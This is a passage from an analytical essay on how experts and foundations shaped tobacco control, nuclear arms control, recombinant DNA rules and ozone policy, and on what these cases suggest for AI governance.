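The best outcome studies in this field examine "truth", an advertising campaign launched across the United States in February 2000 by the foundation that the Master Settlement created. Its advertisements attacked the tobacco companies instead of telling teenagers not to smoke. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to show how many people tobacco killed each day.

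CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, describes two studies by Farrelly and colleagues. Both compared television markets, some of which received far more of the advertising than others. The first, from 2005, used annual surveys of about 50,000 school pupils from 1997 to 2002. Smoking fell fastest where pupils had the most exposure. From 1999 to 2002, the share of pupils who smoked fell by 7.3 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that it would have fallen by 5.7 points without the campaign. By that estimate, the advertising accounted for about 22 per cent of the decline, or some 300,000 fewer young smokers.

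In the second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009) followed 8,904 adolescents with yearly interviews. They measured exposure in gross rating points, which multiply the percentage of the target audience reached by the number of times each person sees an advertisement. An increase of 10,000 points, equal to 100 viewings per person, was associated with a 20 per cent lower risk of starting to smoke. By this estimate, the campaign stopped about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by 2004.

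Both studies adjusted for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but neither assigned advertising at random, so markets with heavy exposure may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Florida provides a rough check because it ran the original version of the campaign, then cut the budget from $78 million to $1 million by 2003. According to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, smoking among older teenagers there rose afterwards.

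The effect may not last into adulthood. Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, followed people from the last year of high school to the age of 19 or 20. Among about 7,500 who had never smoked, those exposed to more anti-smoking advertising were no less likely to start. Colston and colleagues suggest that the benefit fades, or that measures of television viewing miss what young people see online.

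Tobacco companies ran their own campaign, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke". Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that young people who remembered the campaign became more likely to say they intended to smoke soon.

### Bloomberg's money and the lives it may have saved

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, has paid for much of the campaign outside rich countries. In 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies put its total commitment since 2005 at $1.58 billion, covering more than 110 low- and middle-income countries. It pays for research, legal help, media campaigns and training to promote six measures that the WHO recommends under the name MPOWER:

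- monitoring tobacco use
- smoke-free public places
- help with quitting
- warnings
- bans on advertising
- higher taxes

In 2015, it also set up a fund with the Gates Foundation for countries whose tobacco laws the companies challenge under trade agreements. Many small countries would otherwise struggle to pay for their legal defense.

Bloomberg Philanthropies notes that global smoking fell from 22.7 to 17.5 per cent after 2007. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a partner in Bloomberg's programme, says it has helped to save over 35 million lives. But global smoking was already falling, and nobody seems to have separated the effect of Bloomberg's money from that of governments, the WHO and rising awareness.

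Large totals of lives saved generally come from models. In 2018 Levy and colleagues published the best-known estimate for the WHO's measures, that those adopted at the highest level between 2007 and 2014 would prevent nearly 22 million deaths. Lyle and Hendrie (2024), in *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies*, rebuilt the model and arrived at 28.3 million for policies adopted up to 2020. In simplified form, it works like this:

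deaths prevented = smokers × long-term fall in smoking × share of smokers whom smoking would kill

Suppose a country has 10 million smokers, a new law will eventually reduce smoking by 8 per cent, and smoking kills half of those who continue. The law then prevents 400,000 deaths. A researcher could calculate this before anyone had quit, because the 8 per cent is an assumption in the model. The assumed effects come from studies in rich countries, adjusted for factors such as enforcement. The effect of packet warnings is also doubled for poorer countries, where fewer people know the risks.

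Such a model is useful for comparing policies, but it cannot show that a country's smoking fell as predicted. Lyle and Hendrie cite more direct evidence from a study of 126 countries, in which each extra measure adopted at the highest level was associated with a fall in smoking of about 0.9 percentage points. However, some of those countries may have adopted the measures because smoking was already becoming unpopular.

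### Did the tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

In 2003 the WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that commits countries to tobacco control policies. By 2019, 181 countries had joined, but the United States has never ratified it. The treaty is a remarkable diplomatic achievement, and advocates of other global treaties often cite it.

In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) tested whether the treaty reduced smoking. They used data on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries that account for over 95 per cent of the world total. Nearly every country had joined the treaty, which left no good comparison group, so they estimated what consumption would have been without it in two ways. They extended the trend from before 2003, and they separately predicted each country's consumption from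 its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development.

Neither method showed that global consumption fell any faster after 2003. By 2008, the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than the second method predicted, but the difference was well within the margin of error. By 2013, however, adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poorer countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have moved their marketing and lobbying to places with weaker rules. Rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries.

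*Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), a reply to the study, accepted its overall conclusions but stressed the long-term value of treaties. Hoffman and colleagues had already acknowledged that ten years might be too short to see the effects.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, found a more favourable result. They compared trends before and after ratification in 170 countries, counting smokers instead of cigarettes and excluding China. After ten years, there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than expected from earlier trends, a reduction of 15.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the true effect could be tiny. Relative to earlier trends, the share of young people who smoked fell about three times as fast in the 23 countries that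 also raised tobacco taxes substantially.

The two studies measure different things, so both could be right about the world as a whole. Their results for rich and poor countries are harder to reconcile. Hoffman and colleagues found gains in rich countries and losses in poorer ones, while Paraje and colleagues found the largest gains in the poorest countries and a slower decline in youth smoking in rich ones. Leaving out China does not explain the difference, since Hoffman and colleagues still found no global effect without it. Both studies rely on guesses about how trends would have continued, and their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about either.

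The policies that the treaty recommends have better evidence behind them than the treaty itself, but their adoption remains uneven. Gartner and Hall (2024), in *Mixed progress in global tobacco control*, report that 71 per cent of the world's people lived in a country with at least one of the WHO's measures by the end of 2022, but call the record mixed even in rich countries. The health gains are uneven too. In *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries*, three countries accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the lung cancer deaths avoided among women.

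### The dispute over e-cigarettes

Specialists who agree about cigarettes are divided over e-cigarettes, which deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. Opponents fear that flavoured products addict teenagers who would never have smoked. Defenders reply that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, and randomised trials show that it helps some smokers quit. If the defenders are right, a ban on flavours could lead some people back to cigarettes.

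Bloomberg Philanthropies took the first side. In 2019 it began funding campaigns against teenage vaping in American states and cities, and in 2023 it set aside another $140 million for this work. It says it has supported the passage of 55 state and local flavour bans. The share of high school students who vape fell from 27.5 per cent in 2019 to 14.1 per cent in 2022. But the federal government also raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21, and the pandemic kept many teenagers at home, so the bans may not have caused much of the fall.

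Critics object more strongly when the money comes from abroad. Vaping360's *Bloomberg Commits Another $420 Million to Tobacco Control*, from an outlet that covers the vaping trade, claims that Bloomberg's money "buys prohibition in poor countries". In 2021, members of the Philippine House of Representatives investigated grants that the country's drug regulator had accepted from Bloomberg-funded groups while it was writing rules on e-cigarettes. A 2022 law moved much of the regulator's authority over vaping to the trade department and lowered the minimum age for buying e-cigarettes from 21 to 18. The grants were probably not the only cause of this change, but they gave politicians who wanted looser rules a good argument.

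In 2017 India's government stopped the Public Health Foundation of India from receiving foreign donations, partly because it accused the group of using them to lobby on tobacco. The government also investigated how Bloomberg's charity funded other Indian groups. Yet India banned e-cigarettes two years later. Suspicion of foreign donors can therefore hurt local organisations without defeating the policy they want.

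The industry has funded non-profits too. Philip Morris International paid to set up the organisation now called Global Action to End Smoking, which supports less harmful alternatives to cigarettes. Expose Tobacco, a watchdog project that Bloomberg funds, reports in *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026) that the organisation made 60 grants in 2022 and 38 in 2025, and suggests that researchers may be refusing its money.

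Neither side had clearly won by late 2026. The FDA recently allowed 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to carry the claim that switching to them from cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases, according to Global Action to End Smoking's *Global Action Community Newsletters* (2026). Some states have tried to rid shops of illegal e-cigarettes by publishing a directory of products that may be sold. In September, CDC Foundation's *New Study Finds E-Cigarette Directory Laws Did Not Lead to Sustained Reductions* (2026) reported that these laws had not led to a lasting drop in sales of flavoured products.

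### What tobacco campaigners had on their side

Tobacco campaigners could count the deaths from smoking, which kills about seven million people a year. Researchers could follow smokers and non-smokers for decades, compare them, and estimate how many deaths a tax would prevent. Campaigners could also pile up 1,200 body bags to represent the previous day's victims. People who want to regulate a new technology often have to argue about harms that have not happened yet.

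The science was also settled early. After 1964, the companies could delay regulation by paying people to cast doubt on the evidence, but they could not find many independent experts who thought cigarettes were safe. Campaigning on e-cigarettes has been much harder because qualified people disagree about them, even though the campaign has the same donors and many of the same organisations. Such disagreement is normal with a new technology, and an industry may not have to manufacture it.

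Finally, cigarettes have no strategic value. A government that taxed them gave up some jobs and perhaps some revenue, but it did not worry that cheaper cigarettes would give a rival a military advantage. China had a larger stake than most, because state-owned companies sell most of its tobacco. It joined the treaty anyway, but according to Paraje and colleagues, smoking among people under 25 rose from 10.7 to 13.1 per cent over the next ten years. Governments that expect a new technology to make them richer or more powerful may be just as reluctant to restrict it, even if they sign a treaty.

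## What did scientists and foundations achieve on nuclear arms?

American scientists helped put civilians in charge of atomic energy in 1946. In 1991, experts paid by foundations helped write the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of former Soviet warheads. The part that scientists and foundations played in the better-known treaties is harder to establish, because presidents and Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to sign them. Several of those treaties have ended, and none has limited the American and Russian arsenals since February 2026.

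Movements usually struggle to change military policy, so even partial successes are informative. But historians study these episodes largely because something came of them.

### Taking the atom away from the army

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the War Department sent Congress a bill that would have let serving officers run the country's atomic programme and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee handling the bill planned one day of hearings. Scientists who had built the bomb objected, formed a federation and went to Washington to explain nuclear physics to willing members of Congress. They wanted civilians to run the programme and researchers to be free to publish basic science.

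The atomic bomb was new, and almost nobody in Washington except the scientists understood it. A new Senate committee under Brien McMahon took the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser and wrote a rival bill, which President Truman signed in August 1946. The law created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians.

The War Department's bill had seemed likely to pass within weeks, but the scientists' protests gave Truman's budget officials time to argue that it left the president too little control over the programme. There is a fairly strong case that the protests changed the outcome, though Truman might have dropped the bill anyway because of his officials' objections. The scientists had less success with the details. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress added severe secrecy rules, with the death penalty for the worst offences. The civilian commission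 also went on to build a far larger arsenal than the army had.

Many of the same scientists cared more about international control, which they failed to achieve. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals from this period to give an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The United States presented one of them, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent, and Cold War tension, secrecy and worries about sovereignty eroded the remaining support. The scientists had no influence over Stalin, although they could affect a dispute between two groups of American officials.

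### Baby teeth, black boxes and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The accident drew public attention to fallout, and scientists then supplied evidence that sustained it. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. Researchers in St. Louis asked families to send in their children's baby teeth, and found that radioactive strontium from the tests was building up in the teeth. Much of the political pressure, however, came from worried parents.

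From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament in private. Many of them could report back to their governments. In 1962, participants proposed "black boxes", sealed automatic instruments that would detect underground explosions and reduce the need for foreign inspectors.

The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited Pugwash. Their testimony is some evidence of its influence, but the text of the treaty gives it little support. The governments still couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests, so they left out both those tests and the black boxes. Pugwash may have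 contributed more by convincing each side that the other was serious.

The main rival explanation for the treaty is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into looking for an agreement. Both also hoped to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. The fallout campaign helps explain why they started by banning the tests that voters feared most. The campaign succeeded in reducing fallout but didn't stop the arms race, since the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

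If Pugwash did help, it cost little. Its American branch wanted $50,000 for 1963 and in most years made do with about half its target. But the first conference depended on Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist who insisted on holding it in Pugwash, the Canadian town where he had a lodge. Eaton was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the group. The scientists eventually rejected him as a sponsor and then struggled to replace his money. Karnofsky thinks Pugwash seems to be a strong example of philanthropy reducing a catastrophic risk, though he acknowledges he had not reviewed a detailed case for its impact.

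### The argument against missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's long-range missiles. It is probably the best-known success attributed to an epistemic community. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued for that attribution in 1992, in the journal issue where Haas set out the concept.

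The experts had to explain why a defence could be dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the other side's missiles. One country then builds interceptors that can stop 100 warheads:

warheads that get through = warheads launched − 100

The interceptors are nearly useless against a full attack because 900 warheads still get through. But if the country with the interceptors strikes first, its enemy has only 100 missiles left to fire back, and the interceptors stop them all. That might tempt the leaders of the country with the interceptors to attack in a crisis. The enemy can restore its ability to retaliate by doubling its force to 2,000 missiles, of which 200 would survive and 100 would get through. Both countries would have spent a fortune without becoming safer.

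According to Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, there was no theory of arms control until the start of the Kennedy administration, when academics did most of the work of developing one. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, summarise how opponents of missile defence then gained influence by largely agreeing on concrete policy goals, putting the ethical case to the public, and building links with both American officials and Soviet scientists.

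Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, adopted much of their reasoning. When he presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin thought it absurd to object to defence, but five years later his government signed the treaty. This change is good evidence for Adler's account, because Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument from American colleagues for years.

The treaty also had practical and political causes. Missile defence was very expensive and might not have worked, the Soviet Union feared America's technical lead, and President Nixon wanted an agreement. The experts also had some public support. When the army planned to install nuclear-armed interceptors near several large American cities, residents protested, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. The experts probably deserve more credit for the decision to limit defences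 as well as missiles than for the two governments reaching an agreement at all. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### The Freeze and Gorbachev's scientists

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the proposal, known as the Freeze, without knowing any deterrence theory. President Reagan's new weapons and his officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war made the public more receptive to it. In June 1982 up to a million people attended a rally in New York, and that autumn voters approved the Freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

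The superpowers never adopted the Freeze, so scholars debate its indirect effects. David Meyer, who wrote a history of the movement, thinks it grew partly because Reagan had shut moderate arms control specialists out of government. These specialists made the campaign more respectable, then gradually returned to ordinary politics once official talks resumed. Jeffrey Knopf concluded that protest helped push Reagan's administration into negotiating, partly by making Congress less willing to pay for new missiles.

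Reagan did soften his language, saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But he also seems to have sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, and he had always planned to negotiate once America had rearmed. In 1984 he won 49 states against a Democrat who supported the Freeze, so the movement's popularity had not hurt him much.

On the Soviet side, a few scientists had more direct influence. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) describes how three American foundations (the Carnegie Corporation, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones) supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who advised Mikhail Gorbachev on disarmament. The foundations also paid for experiments that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, ran on ways to check compliance. In 1986 the Council installed instruments near the main Soviet test site, a step that showed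 Gorbachev would accept foreign monitoring.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* credits such contacts with helping bring about the Soviet pause in nuclear testing from 1985 to 1987, among other concessions. He also explains why they could matter more in Moscow than in Washington. Outsiders found it hard to reach the top of the Soviet state, but a leader they persuaded could change policy almost at once. American experts could easily get a meeting in Washington, but they then had to win over Congress, the Pentagon and the president.

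Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the founder of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. This is unusually direct evidence of their influence, although people tend to be generous when they thank someone in person. The rival explanation is that the Soviet economy could not support the arms race, which gave Gorbachev a reason to promote advisers who told him that cuts were safe. Reagan's admirers add that the American build-up forced him to make cuts. The scientists gave him proposals he could act on and some confidence that the United States would not exploit Soviet cuts, though they probably didn't create his wish to make them.

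### Two weeks in November 1991

The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory when it began to break up after a failed coup in August 1991. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, returned from Moscow worried about who would control them. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed using the defence budget to help secure the weapons and to provide humanitarian aid. Many of their colleagues saw this as foreign aid and the White House gave little support, so Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan.

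At Harvard, a team under Ashton Carter had just completed *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet system for controlling its weapons might fail and what the United States could do about it. Carnegie and MacArthur had paid for the work. Carter later recalled that the team had a study but no audience among people in power. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, knew the senators and arranged one. Soskis reconstructs the sequence from memoirs, foundation records and other histories:

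- 13 November: Nunn and Aspin withdraw their plan
- 19 November: Carter briefs Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, then stays behind with three of their aides to draft a bill
- 21 November: Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast
- 25 November: the Senate passes the Nunn–Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8
- 12 December: President Bush signs it

By 2009 the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 155 bombers.

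The Nunn–Aspin plan failed, but a similar plan passed less than two weeks later, after the briefing. The briefing was not the only difference between the two attempts, although some accounts treat the first as a scientific control. Lugar had made the effort bipartisan, and the sponsors now presented the plan as defence rather than aid. Soviet officials and researchers had also come to Washington to ask for help, and one dissertation that Soskis cites gives these visitors the most credit for the senators' sense of crisis.

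Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. Soskis concludes that such a law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly not as quickly. A delay could have mattered, because Congress was about to go home for the year and the Soviet Union ceased to exist on 26 December. As Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict, the experts helped powerful allies do what they already wanted to do. Two of the experts later took charge of the resulting programme, William Perry as defence secretary and Carter as the assistant secretary who oversaw it. Perry had attended the meeting on 19 November.

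### Were briefings more effective than marches?

| | The Freeze | Nunn–Lugar |
|---|---|---|
| Active supporters | Millions of voters and marchers | A few dozen experts, aides and legislators |
| Request | Stop making nuclear weapons | Pay to secure and destroy Soviet ones |
| Main obstacle | A president who wanted new weapons | Dislike of foreign aid |
| Vote in Congress | House, 278 to 149 (1983) | Senate, 86 to 8 (1991) |
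| Legal effect | None | Authorised the spending |

The experts appear to have achieved far more than the Freeze, and a mass movement could not have drafted a workable plan for guarding Soviet warheads in a week, as they did. But they also asked for much less, from a Congress that had just watched the country's main enemy collapse. No American industry stood to lose, and American contractors did some of the work. The Freeze asked a popular president to abandon the centre of his defence policy, and it's hard to believe a breakfast briefing would have persuaded him. The specialists who might have given one had lost their access to the White House, which is partly why they joined the marchers.

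The two efforts were also connected. Carnegie began its programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, at the height of the Freeze, and cited the public discussion of nuclear war as one of its reasons. That programme later became the one that paid for Carter's work. Public alarm in the early 1980s may therefore have helped the experts of 1991 get funding.

The foundations had also funded this expertise long before it was clear how it would be used. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years, much of it for research on security cooperation. When the Soviet Union began to collapse, the researchers already knew the subject and one another.

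### Who pays nuclear analysts?

Companies and governments, as well as foundations, fund research on nuclear policy. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation*, examined the donors of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks. They found that 58 per cent had taken money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91 per cent from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56 per cent from both. These figures imply that 93 per cent had taken money from at least one of the two groups, although the article says all of them had. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington received at least $1.57 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies in a single year.

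The broad definition covers 39 governments, including every NATO member, so a grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts the same as one from Lockheed Martin. Donations for work on other subjects also count.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants about the effects of the funding. Direct censorship was rare, but one researcher had resigned after a director cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One grant manager, who worked for a weapons company, hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests.

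Egeland and Pelopidas think a third effect, which they call filtering, matters most. A donor doesn't need to change anyone's opinion if it can choose whose work to fund. Analysts who sincerely support nuclear deterrence find jobs more easily, while those who question it leave the field or never enter it. The study's thirteen interviews can show that this happens but not how often. The study did not test the effect of donors who favour disarmament, though they could filter opinions in the same way. Krepon, who calls philanthropy central to the success of arms control, wrote his history of the subject with MacArthur's help.

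### MacArthur leaves the field

In 2015, after more than three decades of funding nuclear work, the MacArthur Foundation adopted a much more ambitious goal. It wanted countries to agree by 2030 to stop producing the uranium and plutonium needed for weapons, and to eliminate their stocks. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the strategy for the foundation, which had by then made 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

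The evaluators found plenty of good research and some policy gains in particular countries. Grantees had contributed to the closure of an American plutonium plant, for example, and to plans for Japan's surplus plutonium. They had also kept experts and officials from rival countries talking. But the international agreements the strategy relied on were collapsing, and Gienapp and colleagues saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to a stable system by 2025. They attributed this partly to the limited role outside groups can play when governments aren't looking for agreements. The first Trump administration doubted the value of many of the treaties the grantees were trying to save.

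In early 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field. MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explained that the foundation could not see how to reach its goals in time. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington think tank, was puzzled that MacArthur hadn't simply changed its strategy. A single MacArthur grant had recently equalled a quarter of his organisation's annual budget. The evaluators had judged only one plan for nuclear materials, so their findings did not oblige the foundation to leave the whole field.

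The effect on the field was large because there were few other donors. The Hewlett Foundation had already ended its nuclear programme, which ran from 2008 to 2014 (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015). Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, cites MacArthur's estimate that it supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected that, even after counting new funders, the field would be short about $5 million a year, a small sum for a rich foundation but enough to threaten a good part of the field.

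The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on a gradual exit from the nuclear field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten core organisations it supported had found at least some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work. The evaluation also found that the field "has not engaged the public in building political power" behind its aims, a weakness that more grants of the same kind would not have fixed. The specialists had few voters to call on when their access to officials became less useful.

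### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy and restored inspections. The Senate approved it 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. In *A Tale of Two Victories*, Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that finances work against nuclear weapons, credits philanthropy with a crucial role in that result.

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September, the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations should already have begun, according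 to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not commit to cutting weapons, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Kimball welcomed the statement and asked for action on disarmament.

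The experts' ideas have lasted better than many of the agreements. The 1963 test ban is still in force, but the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles are not. Nunn–Lugar's results are harder to undo. Russia ended most of its cooperation with the programme years ago and can build new missiles, but it can't recover the ones that contractors cut up in the 1990s.

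### Which parallels with AI hold?

Advocates of government control of advanced AI often cite this history, and so do funders. Open Philanthropy's post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* recounts Nunn–Lugar's achievements. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found both useful parallels and serious differences.

One parallel with AI is that a shocking new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, senior American officials seriously discussed giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. But most such proposals fail. The Baruch Plan suggests that a rival power will reject any plan that appears to lock in another country's lead, and this probably applies to an AI agreement between the United States and China.

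The comparison also partly holds for physical materials. A country can't make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and developers of the most capable AI need large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Governments might therefore monitor chips much as inspectors monitor uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. People can also copy a trained model once its developer has released it, which they can't do with nuclear material. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review still think that governments could make checks on AI about as reliable as those on nuclear weapons if they concentrated on hardware and prepared early.

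Other differences affect how much influence experts can have. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies lead AI development. The atomic scientists of 1945 had to defeat the War Department's bill, but they did not face an industry with large revenues to protect. AI also has many civilian uses, so restricting it would deprive far more people of something they value. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but specialists still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

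Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails, because it can show which policies will not transfer. That seems right, although the nuclear age is only one case.

Nunn–Lugar is an attractive precedent for a donor, but it is perhaps the least similar case to AI. The countries holding the weapons wanted help getting rid of them, while AI companies and their governments expect to gain from building more capable systems. The ABM Treaty is closer, because experts had to persuade two rivals that a technology both were developing could leave them less safe. Stix and Maas conclude from it that AI specialists should cooperate on shared policies despite their disagreements, since officials may otherwise treat them as a collection of interest groups. However, the specialists of the 1960s could agree on a policy partly because they largely agreed on the danger.

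## What do campaigns on genes, ozone and weapons show?

Experts largely wrote the first rules on genetic engineering and did much to bring about the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Complying with both turned out to be cheap. European campaigners, by contrast, stopped new genetically modified (GM) crops for years, although most specialists thought the crops were safe. Campaigns on weapons have had mixed results. In 1997, 122 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines, fourteen months after a Canadian minister set the deadline for signing it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

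### Biologists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment.

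In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest kinds of experiment. There is no good evidence that anyone broke the pause. The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to special rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

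The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The NIH could withdraw its grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines, although they were not law. Companies had no such reason to comply, but few were affected because Genentech, the best-known early firm to use the technique, was less than three months old.

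The evidence that the scientists caused this policy is unusually good. Their letter asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, the NIH did so within months, and the guidelines closely followed what the Asilomar meeting had recommended. But the scientists had a great advantage over most expert movements, because the people they wanted to restrain were themselves and their colleagues.

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the rules to companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, independent of the NIH, to regulate the research. Many scientists who had supported the pause now lobbied against legislation. They had new evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and they warned that a law would be harder to relax than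 guidelines. Kennedy stopped backing his bill that autumn, and none of the bills had passed by the end of 1978, when the NIH loosened its rules.

The lobbying probably helped to defeat the bills, but they were easy to defeat. No one had fallen ill, congressional committees disagreed about who should regulate, and most bills fail anyway. The scientists were now defending existing policy, which usually gives a lobby much better odds than seeking change.

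### Did self-regulation keep the public out?

Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and scientists alone had decided to lift it. The organisers of Asilomar chose who came. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda because they wanted to settle laboratory safety in a few days. Historians such as Susan Wright have argued that defining the problem this narrowly helped the scientists keep control of it. Molecular biologists know more than voters about whether bacteria will escape from a laboratory, but not about whether anyone should genetically alter people.

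In the scientists' defence, they invited journalists to Asilomar and published their recommendations. Stix and Maas cite the view that this openness raised public interest and gave policymakers a better-informed discussion of biotechnology.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides some evidence of what the public would have decided. In the summer of 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings on a recombinant DNA laboratory that Harvard planned to build, and the council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments. It then appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer but no molecular biologists. After months of questioning experts on both sides, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these terms city law in February 1977.

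The charge is therefore fair for Asilomar, but less so for the whole period from 1974 to 1978. Residents got a say, though only because local politicians insisted. They reached almost the same conclusion about laboratory safety as the scientists, so the scientists might have lost little from a more open process. Nobody tested whether the two groups would also agree on the subjects that Asilomar had left out.

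### The ozone treaty and the price of a spray can

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

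ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to repeat the process, perhaps 100,000 times. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer.

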